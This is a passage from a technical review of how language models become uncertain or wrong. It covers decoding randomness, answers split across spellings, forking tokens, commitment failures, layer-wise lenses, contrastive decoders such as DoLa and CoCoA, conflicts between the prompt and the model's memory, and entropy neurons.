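| Saint | 0.244 | The right answer |
| C | 0.131 | The right answer |
| St | 0.115 | The right answer |

The tokens that can begin the right answer have a combined probability of 0.50, but "Mos" is more likely than any one of them. Greedy decoding therefore chooses "Mos", and the model gives a wrong answer.

Three separate effects can influence what a model writes in a case like this:

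- Different answers compete. The model gives a lot of probability both to the cathedral and to something that begins with "Mos".
- The right answer's probability splits among its spellings, so none of them beats "Mos".
- If the decoding procedure samples, chance helps to decide which token it picks.

Greedy decoding removes only the randomness, which in this example makes the result worse. Sampling at temperature 1 would start the right answer about half the time, while greedy decoding never would. Even lowering the temperature to 0.5 would make "Mos" slightly more likely than all the right spellings together, because it squares the probabilities, which favours the largest one.

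This section covers competition visible in the output probabilities. Signals can also conflict inside the network, between its layers or between its memory and the prompt. Those conflicts are discussed in the next section.

### Randomness from sampling

Sampling can turn a right answer into a wrong one without making the model less certain. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) measured how often this happens. For each of five models and three sets of questions, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then raised the temperature in steps of 0.2, up to 2, and asked each question ten times at each setting.

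Accuracy fell for every model as the temperature rose, and in some cases the smaller models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy. Answers with higher entropy at the start tended to go wrong at lower temperatures, but the correlation was moderate (about −0.48 for most models).

However, the experiment could only show losses, because it left out every question that the model got wrong at temperature 0. Sampling would sometimes have corrected those answers, as it would for Saint Basil's Cathedral. Temperatures above 1 also make a model's probabilities flatter than the ones it learned, so the largest losses are weak evidence about ordinary use.

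Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on questions about computer-generated documents at four temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60 per cent of cases, but most models made up fewer answers at higher temperatures when the documents didn't contain the information. Temperature usually had a small effect on accuracy. For six models that Roig examined closely, the gap between the best and worst temperatures was 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points. The models could read the facts in the documents, so the figures may differ for questions that test memory.

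Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it sometimes doesn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order depends on details such as the number of chips and how many prompts the system processes at once. These differences change which token is chosen only when the top two are almost tied.

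*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. In one greedy run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. The two texts were identical up to that token and differed afterwards. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 hardware and batch settings. The variation disappeared with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

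*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) confirms that the rounding causes these differences. A small model's greedy outputs in two different 16-bit number formats agreed only 41 per cent of the time, but repeating a run in the same format always reproduced the text exactly. When two greedy runs differ, therefore, two tokens usually already had nearly equal probabilities.

### One answer, several spellings

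Semantic entropy merges different wordings of an answer before measuring uncertainty, but ordinary decoding picks tokens without merging them, so wordings of the same answer compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and studied it in multiple-choice tasks in which a model's answer is the option with the highest probability. If the right option is "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count toward it, and a wrong option may win. The paper's remedy adjusts each option's score for how likely the model finds that option given the task but not the particular question.

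*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the amount of probability lost this way:

SFC = Σ [P(G | x) − P(a | x)], summed over the options a

Here x is the question and G is the set of all strings that mean the same as option a, including a itself. The loss can change the model's choice only if the probability outside the listed options is greater than the gap between the top two. Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.6, the correct option "whirlpool bath" has 0.3, and all unlisted strings share 0.1. Even if every unlisted string meant "whirlpool bath", its total would be only 0.4, so "puddle" would still win. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 instead, counting the unlisted strings that mean "whirlpool bath" could make it the winner.

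Splitting probability among several spellings of the right answer can therefore lead the model to answer wrongly only if a particular wrong answer is already fairly likely. Otherwise, the model writes one of the correct spellings.

### Why uncertainty gathers at a few tokens

Most of the tokens in an answer involve almost no choice. The total entropy of an answer Y is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, each calculated after the earlier tokens are known:

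H(Y) = H(Y₁) + E[H(Y₂ | Y₁)] + E[H(Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂)] + …

Suppose a model gives "Marie Curie" and "Lise Meitner" a probability of 0.5 each, and each name is two tokens long. The first token has an entropy of 1 bit. The first name then determines the surname, so the second token has an entropy of zero. If the two answers were "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine", the first token would have an entropy of zero and the second would have an entropy of 1 bit. In both cases, all the uncertainty is at the token where the answers first differ.

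Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this pattern in over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote while reasoning step by step through competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.693 if the calculation uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same lopsided pattern in two collections of mathematical reasoning.

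The lowest-entropy tokens mostly finished something already under way, such as a word, a piece of code or part of a formula. The highest-entropy ones included "however", "because", "suppose" and "wait", which can send an argument in a new direction. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens".

To test whether high-entropy tokens act as forks, the researchers changed the temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere did more damage than raising it at the high-entropy tokens, and could make the model write nonsense. Variation at the high-entropy tokens therefore seems to help the model find a solution, whereas variation in the middle of a word or formula mostly causes mistakes.

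High entropy often has nothing to do with competing answers. A model choosing between "thus" and "so" can have the same entropy as one choosing between two dates. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the tokens that plan a solution with the 30 per cent of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest mainly reflected choices of phrasing or calculation that left the overall approach unchanged.

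### How one token can settle an answer

A more direct way to find a fork is to change a token and see whether the final answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5. They began with one response to each question. At every position in it, they tried each alternative token w with a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 continuations from each one. They then combined the final answers into a distribution for that position:

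P(answer at position t) = Σ P(w | earlier text) × P(answer | earlier text, w)

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer was Robin Tunney, and through the first 33 tokens, continuations most often ended with that answer. The response then named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. From that token on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The model then placed her in a film she wasn't in.

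Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, produced an answer that was less common than the right one among the sampled continuations. It also matters where one measures certainty, because the model's confidence rose from about 40 per cent at the start of the response to nearly 100 per cent at the end, though it received no new information in between.

The distribution of final answers changed abruptly at least once in 63 per cent of responses for joining the last letters of four names, 43 per cent for exam questions from many subjects, 27 per cent for school mathematics and zero per cent for tracking coin flips. Each figure comes from about 30 questions. Some of the changes occurred at surprising places, such as an opening bracket.

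Later work suggests that such forks are real but less common than these results imply. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two open models with 8 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 continuations per alternative. Most of the apparent fluctuation disappeared. This is expected, since the error in an estimated share falls with the square root of the number of samples. If half of all continuations end in a given answer, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 samples and 3.5 with 200. The distribution of answers then barely moved for long stretches, separated by a few sharp changes.

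Once a model has written a wrong answer, it often produces false claims to support it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports tests using questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and followed with a false explanation. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent. The models could evidently identify many of the claims as false, but still produced them to fit what they had already written.

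*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a similar effect between the claims in longer answers. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to be unsupported, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Some of this must be because models make more mistakes on subjects they know little about. Restricting the comparison to answers with both supported and unsupported claims reduced the range to between 1.08 and 1.71. This only partly controls for gaps in knowledge, because neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure detail.

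### Probability on the right answer

If one token can settle an answer, the model's probabilities at that token should show whether the right answer was still available. Yeom and colleagues call the position of that token the commitment step, and they take it to be the first token in short factual answers from instruction-tuned models.

For each question, they took the list of accepted answers, usually 5 to 20 names, and added variants with different capitals and spacing. They then collected the first token of every variant into a set S and added up the probabilities:

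P_mass = Σ P(v | question), summed over the tokens v in S

In the Saint Basil's example, P_mass is 0.50. Calculating it requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can help explain errors but can't detect them while the model is in use.

Yeom and colleagues gave nine instruction-tuned models 3,000 questions each, from TriviaQA and a collection of Google searches, and used greedy decoding. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass is at least 0.2. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of each model's wrong answers.

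| Model | Commitment failures | First token fits the right answer | First token doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16.5% | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 31.5% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.7% | 34.7% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.7% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 23.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% |

Between 16 and 47 per cent of wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size in both families. The number of commitment failures also rose, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest, so the share didn't rise only because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds.

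Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning, which they think makes models put more probability on one answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) supports the idea that post-training concentrates probability. It converts entropy into an effective number of choices per token, and finds that post-training usually reduces this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response, the number can fall from 12 to 1.2.

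Yeom and colleagues found that when the first token was wrong, its average probability rose with model size in instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In most base models, it stayed near 0.3 regardless of size. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make large models assign a higher probability to the wrong first tokens they choose.

It is less clear that instruction tuning makes commitment failures more common. The comparison for the largest models depends on how much probability the right answer must have:

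| Model | At least 0.1 | At least 0.2 | At least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 44.3% | 40.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 54.9% | 41.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 53.6% | 47.0% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 55.7% | 39.5% | 20.2% |

At 0.1, the base models have more commitment failures, and at 0.4 they have far fewer. The rate also rises with size in the Llama base models, from 18 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 40 per cent at 70 billion, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. The smaller Qwen base models don't help settle this because they usually begin with a line break instead of an answer, so their first token isn't the commitment step.

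### How much did the models know?

The paper's subtitle says that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer", but most of the commitment failures are weak evidence for this. In about 80 per cent of them, the model began with a token that fits the right answer and then wrote something else, such as "Adam Levine" when the answer was "Adam Smith". If a model gives "Adam Levine" a probability of 0.28 and "Adam Smith" only 0.02, then "Adam" has a probability of 0.30, and P_mass counts all of it as support for Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that P_mass can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

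A single letter is even less informative. Spellings in capitals were left out because one-letter tokens could begin too many different answers. In the Saint Basil's example, however, "C" supplies about a quarter of the right answer's probability.

In the largest instruction-tuned models, the second token usually fitted the right answer too (77 per cent of such cases for Qwen2.5 72B and 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B). The models also chose that token with almost no uncertainty. Yeom and colleagues interpret this as the models committing early to a wrong phrase, as when a model writes "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington".

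Another possibility is that some of these answers were right. The researchers graded answers by matching text against the list of accepted names, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as an error. Such an answer would also begin with the right tokens and have low entropy, which is the pattern they found. Their example is puzzling, because a simple search for "George Washington" would match "George Washington Carver" and mark the answer correct. If larger models more often give correct answers in unlisted forms, grading errors could account for part of the rise with size. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would help settle this.

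The stricter test counts only the cases in which the first token didn't fit any accepted answer. These make up 3 to 10 per cent of all wrong answers. Their share also generally rises with model size, although Qwen's is 6.0 per cent at both 9 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Even in these cases, models mostly fail because they give the right answer too little probability in total, and rarely because they split it among spellings. Yeom and colleagues compared 128 such failures in Qwen3.5 9B with 840 correct answers that also had a P_mass of at least 0.2. The likeliest right spelling had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. In the main text, they describe the two groups as having similar support for the right answer, with the failures spreading it over more spellings, but their appendix lists an average P_mass of about 0.26 for the failures and 0.79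 for the correct answers.

Two ratios in the appendix support the same point: the probability of the most likely correct spelling divided by P_mass, and the probability of the wrong token divided by P_mass.

| Case | Likeliest right spelling ÷ P_mass | Wrong token ÷ P_mass |
|---|---|---|
| Saint Basil's example | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, instruction-tuned (median) | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned (median) | 1.00 | 1.65 |
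| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned (median) | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base (median) | 0.81 | 1.13 |

When the second ratio is above 1, the wrong token is more likely than all the right spellings combined, so merging the spellings wouldn't change the result. This is typical of all four models, though Saint Basil's Cathedral is an exception. Yeom and colleagues confirmed this by adding up the probabilities of tokens with the same meaning before choosing. This corrected only about 2 per cent of the failures in the largest instruction-tuned models, and about 6 per cent in their base versions. For Llama 3.1 70B, that is roughly four extra right answers in 3,000 questions.

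The remaining cases involve competition between different answers, which can occur even if the model doesn't know which one is right. If a model gives each of two dates a probability of 0.5, it will be wrong about half the time. Each error will count as a commitment failure because the right date had a probability above 0.2. Narrowing the answer down to two dates takes some knowledge, but the model still has a knowledge gap. Larger models may simply be better at this narrowing. A later section covers experiments with stronger evidence that models give wrong answers despite knowing the right ones.

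The evidence from longer answers is inconsistent. Yeom and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 9B to reply in full sentences and located the word that gave the answer. In the main text, they report that wrong responses had an average P_mass of 0.77 at that word. In the appendix, they describe the same kind of test but report a P_mass near zero throughout the wrong responses, and conclude that the model never had the answer. They don't explain the difference. Entropy was a poor guide to where the answer was, since it peaked at the answer word in only 20 per cent of responses.

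Some of the competition may also come from ambiguous questions, which Min and colleagues found to be common among Google searches. Yeom and colleagues did not remove these questions. If a model split its probability between two readings and the reference answer fitted only one, the result could count as a commitment failure. Yeom and colleagues also did not check separately that the models knew each fact, so their study can't show that competition is a cause in its own right.

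## Conflicting signals inside the network

A transformer computes each next-token distribution through a series of layers, and different layers or components can favour different answers. When two answers compete in the output probabilities, that competition may have begun much earlier in the computation. These conflicts could be a separate cause of low certainty, or they could be how missing knowledge and ambiguity appear inside the network.

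### How a prediction forms

At each position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer adds two updates to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention copies information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part supplies much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the network normalises the state to a standard size and multiplies it by a grid of weights called the unembedding matrix. This gives each token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

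Because every layer adds to the same state, researchers can apply these final steps early. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist, takes the state h after a middle layer and computes:

layer's prediction = softmax(W × normalise(h))

Applying the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer's output gives what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The expected next token, C, might enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer.

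Predictions from a model's early layers are mostly guesses based on how common words are. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) traced predictions through four open models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. Disagreement between an early and a late layer is therefore normal and usually isn't a conflict about facts.

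On multiple-choice questions, the models moved the valid options (A, B, C and D) into the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers and chose between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues checked this by taking the hidden state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserting it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter if the insertion was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it was in a late one.

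### Limits of reading the layers

A middle layer may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed on several models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers, its average predictions had a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits from the final layer's. By comparison, the divergence between the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model is only 0.0068 bits.

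Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training chooses the tuned lens's parameters, A and b, so that its output matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens. When researchers removed features of the hidden state that strongly affected the tuned lens, the model's output tended to change too. However, a lens trained to match the final output may learn to predict an answer from clues in the question before the model has computed it.

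Neither lens shows which information the later layers use. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

### Do layers disagree more when an answer is false?

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examined errors on facts that a model could sometimes give correctly. Jiang, Qi and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat for the same fact in different wordings and compared the right and wrong outputs. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

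For each kind of fact, the researchers used the logit lens to find the layer before the output where the right answer most often ranked first. On average, the right answer ranked first at that layer in 78 per cent of cases when the model answered correctly, but in only 31 per cent when it answered wrongly. It was in the top five in 57 per cent of the wrong cases. So in most failures, as in the Barrow example, the model apparently never retrieved the fact. In some of the others, the right answer ranked first in the middle layers and then lost its lead, which is a conflict between layers.

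These figures are a rough guide to how often answers conflict. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 errors by hand, and only about half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty. The logit lens showed the wrong output only in the last two of the 32 layers, but the tuned lens showed it before layer 20, and in the Barrow example from the first layer. Jiang and colleagues interpret this early appearance as a guess that persisted because the model failed to recall the fact, but the tuned lens could also have been predicting the output.

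A similar reversal occurs in models that describe images. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows cases in which the right word, such as "sheep", ranked above the wrong word, such as "dog", until a late layer reversed their order. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement between components helps to detect errors. At each layer, it applied the logit lens separately to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the combined state, and recorded the entropy of each prediction. A classifier trained on these entropies had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four datasets. Adding a measure of how much the attention and feed-forward predictions differed changed the AUROC by only 0.001 on average and by at most 0.006.

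Each component's uncertainty was therefore the useful signal, and disagreement between components added almost nothing. That uncertainty may partly reflect how unfamiliar the text was. The models processed finished answers, and at least some of the false ones came from the datasets rather than from the model being tested.

Signs of an error often appear before the last layer. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found that the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was largest at the final layer but began several layers earlier. In *DRIFT* (2026), classifiers trained on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states were most accurate around layer 20 of 28, with an AUROC of 0.877. A classifier can use information in the hidden state even if it doesn't affect the next token.

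But settling late is not always a sign of error. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) found that entropy normally stays high through the early and middle layers and falls sharply in the last ones. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a base model's candidate solutions to reasoning problems are more likely to be correct when their entropy falls at a later layer. This is hard to reconcile with *TriLens*, unless recalling a fact and solving a problem produce different patterns across the layers.

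### Choosing words by comparing layers

Some decoding methods use differences between layers to choose the next token. An early and influential one is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DoLa*. It favours tokens that become more likely in later layers:

score(w) = log(late probability of w) − log(early probability of w)

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia. Between an early layer and the final layer, Seattle's probability stays at 0.5 while Olympia's rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Greedy decoding would choose Seattle. DoLa scores each token by the log of its final probability divided by its early probability, so Seattle gets log 1, or 0, and Olympia gets log 6, or 1.79. DoLa therefore chooses Olympia. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the leading token's final probability.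 Otherwise, an implausible token that rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would outscore both cities.

At each step, DoLa chooses the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. This relies on an observation about one of the first Llama models. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, whereas its predictions for simple words such as "the" had settled by the middle layers. The name and date were both right, so the late changes were a sign that those tokens required factual knowledge, not that they were errors.

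On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points across four sizes of Llama. When the models had to pick the single best answer from a list, accuracy rose from 25.6 to 32.2 per cent for the smallest model but changed by about one point or less for the others.

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, start from nearly the opposite idea, that instability in the middle layers is a sign of error. Their decoder is called CoCoA, like the unrelated uncertainty measure mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

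1. The model uses greedy decoding until two or more tokens have similar probabilities.
2. It continues the text from each of those tokens, which produces several candidate phrases.
3. For each phrase, the decoder averages the hidden states at every layer in the middle third of the network. It then measures how much the direction of this average changes from one layer to the next.
4. It chooses the phrase with the best combination of high probability and low change.

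If p is the phrase's probability, D is the average change between layers and α sets the strength of the penalty, the main version's score is:

score = log p × (1 + αD)

Suppose two phrases have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, and changes of 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 1, their scores are −1.19 and −1.15, so the decoder picks the less likely but more stable phrase.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA. "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer, though not usually an informative one.

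| Decoder | Truthful | Informative | "I have no comment" | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66.0% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 37.8% |
| DoLa | 71.8% | 61.5% | 16.8% | 44.1% |
| CoCoA without the penalty (α = 0) | 76.3% | 55.4% | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| CoCoA with the penalty (α = 1) | 80.0% | 62.8% | 22.1% | 50.2% |

Most of the gain in truthfulness came from comparing whole phrases, before the decoder used any information about the layers. The penalty added less than 4 of the 14 points, although it contributed more to the combined score. Among other models, the combined score rose from 49.9 to 53.4 per cent for Mistral 7B but fell from 42.7 to 40.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B. With DoLa, the Qwen model scored only 27.5 per cent because it declined to comment on more than half the questions.

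Subbalakshmi and colleagues also report that their scores separate true from false answers with high statistical significance. But the scores they tested include the phrase's probability, so the result doesn't show that disagreement between layers is informative by itself. A hidden state can also change direction because a layer has added a relevant fact, even when there is no rival answer. DoLa compares predictions and CoCoA compares hidden states, so the two decoders don't directly contradict each other.

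### When the prompt contradicts memory

What a model learned in training can also conflict with its prompt. It may have learned that Paris is the capital of France and then be given a prompt containing a document that names a different city. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the prompt contained misleading worked examples. Accuracy measured at each layer peaked in the middle of the network and then fell, so the later layers seem to have replaced correct answers with ones that followed the examples.

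In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found that a conflict between the prompt and what a model learned in training can make the model more certain. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Without any context, it answered "Joe Biden", and the first token had a raw score of 30.62. When the prompt claimed that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model answered with the false name, and the first token's score was 45.28.

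Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a higher score alone does not make a token more probable. But in this example the top token's lead over the next one also grew, from 4.75 to 13.24. Applying the softmax to the five scores that Zhou and colleagues list gives "Joe" a probability of about 0.98 and the start of "Oliver" more than 0.9999.

For their main experiment, they took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three models answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct one and with the false one. The researchers then selected questions that a model got right more than 60 per cent of the time without a passage but less than 40 per cent of the time with the false one. They estimated uncertainty from the K highest token scores, a₁ to a_K:

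uncertainty = K / [(a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

On the selected questions, models were generally less uncertain, and their uncertainty varied less, when they answered wrongly after reading a false passage than when they answered without a passage. The shift was small for one model, Fanar 9B. Correct passages also lowered uncertainty when they turned wrong answers into right ones. Reading an explicit answer seems to lower uncertainty whether or not that answer is true.

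Unlike entropy, this measure can change when the probabilities stay the same. With two tokens, scores of 10 and 8 give an uncertainty of 0.10, while scores of 20 and 18 give 0.05, but the softmax turns both pairs into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The plots also cover only the most certain tokens in each response, so they don't show that the models' answers became more certain overall.

Zhou and colleagues also kept only cases in which the model clearly followed the false passage. They left out cases in which it was split between the passage and its memory, where conflict may well have lowered certainty. Their results still show that a model can have the right answer available but, when given a passage that contradicts it, give the wrong answer with little sign of doubt.

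### Neurons that adjust certainty

Some neurons, called "entropy neurons", change how certain a network's output is without favouring a particular answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward part, and it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. Entropy neurons add patterns that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

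These patterns affect the output through the final normalisation. In simplified form, if u is the part of the state that determines the token scores and v is the part added by an entropy neuron, the scores are:

scores = W(u + v) / |u + v| ≈ Wu / |u + v|

The vertical bars stand for the size of the state. Because W maps v to nearly zero, the neuron hardly changes the top of the fraction, but it makes the bottom larger. All the scores shrink by the same factor, as they do at a higher temperature. For instance, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If adding v doubles the size of the state, the scores become 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the order stays the same but the model is less certain.

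Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing neurons at their average activity, both with the normalisation free to adjust and with it prevented from adjusting. For ordinary neurons, this made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, preventing the adjustment removed much of their effect. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the explanation. Disabling three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its output by more than 3 per cent but changed its prediction error by only 0.1 per cent. In versions of the model without the normalisation step, disabling them had almost no effect on the error.

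Entropy neurons can limit the loss from confident mistakes. When a text repeats itself, attention components called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict the token that followed it, often with very high probability. In GPT-2 Small, one entropy neuron becomes more active during repetition and makes the prediction less certain. Holding its activity at the level seen during the first copy cut entropy, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, by up to 70 per cent. Disabling the induction heads made the neuron less active, which is causal evidence that they help control it.

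Stolfo and colleagues also identified "token frequency neurons", which move a model's predictions towards or away from how often each token appears in its training text. High-entropy output tends to be closer to those frequencies. A general adjustment to the output can therefore change measured certainty without changing what the model has stored or which answer it ranks first.

Entropy neurons might also help settle conflicts between memory and the prompt, since induction heads copy from the prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The small model Phi-1.5 answered "English" from memory but switched to "Japanese" when the researchers disabled 12 entropy neurons in its last layer.

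Such switches were rare. Of the answers that Phi-1.5 had given from memory, 99.5 per cent stayed the same and 0.4 per cent switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.2 per cent when the researchers disabled random neurons. Answers that had matched neither source switched more often. In Phi-1.5, 2.5 per cent of them switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2 per cent of them switched to the prompt's claim.

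Entropy neurons therefore slightly reduce copying from the prompt but rarely determine whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt. They barely change the ranking of tokens, and Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, so these neurons could change the answer only when two tokens were almost tied. Other parts of the network must usually determine which source the model uses.

### Is internal conflict a separate cause?

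Most of the evidence linking the behavior of layers to false answers is correlational, so it doesn't show that conflict between layers causes the errors. A classifier can detect errors from the entropy of each layer even if that entropy is a by-product of failing to recall the fact. DoLa and CoCoA don't settle this either, because they change which words are selected without changing the conflict inside the network.

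The experiments that intervene in a network are better evidence of causation, but they don't directly test whether conflicting signals cause uncertainty. Disabling entropy neurons shows that these neurons affect certainty, but doesn't show that competing answers do. Inserting a hidden state from another task shows where a model selects between options, but doesn't explain why it is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues combined the logit lens with experiments that switched off individual components, and found that feed-forward parts lowered the right answer's probability when the model went wrong. This helps explain the error, but doesn't show that the conflict made the model less certain. A direct test would weaken one of two competing signals without changing the stored facts, and check whether entropy fell.

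Most conflicts within a model's memory seem to be effects of the other causes of uncertainty. If the right answer appears in the middle layers under one wording and then fades, the model stores the fact too weakly to give it reliably, which is a knowledge gap as defined earlier. Hanna and Mueller found that an ambiguous sentence can activate features for two readings at once. In both cases, fixing the underlying problem should remove the conflict.

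A conflict between what the model has learned and what the prompt says is more plausibly a separate cause of errors. Even when the question is clear and the model has learned the fact well, adding a false passage to the prompt can change its answer. The evidence that such conflicts are also a separate cause of low certainty is weaker, because in the cases that Zhou and colleagues selected, the model usually followed the false passage and was at least as certain as before.

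## Experiments that try to tell the causes apart

The reason for a model's uncertainty matters because different causes call for different remedies:

| Why the answers vary | What would help |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Looking it up, or declining to answer |
| The question has several readings | Asking the user which one they mean |
| Several answers are right | Nothing, since any of them will do |
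| Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token | Greedy decoding or a lower temperature |

A remedy for the wrong cause of uncertainty wastes effort or makes the answer worse. A search for "Who won the cup?" may return the winner of a cup the user didn't mean, and asking the user to clarify won't help a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* gives an example in which changing the decoding method was enough to fix the error. When asked who voiced Gomez in the cartoons based on *The Addams Family*, Gemma 3 27B correctly answered "John Astin" with greedy decoding, but sometimes answered "Ted Cassidy" with sampling.

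Researchers have tried to identify the cause of a model's uncertainty by writing questions for which the cause is known, changing one part of the system at a time, and applying a remedy to see whether the uncertainty falls.

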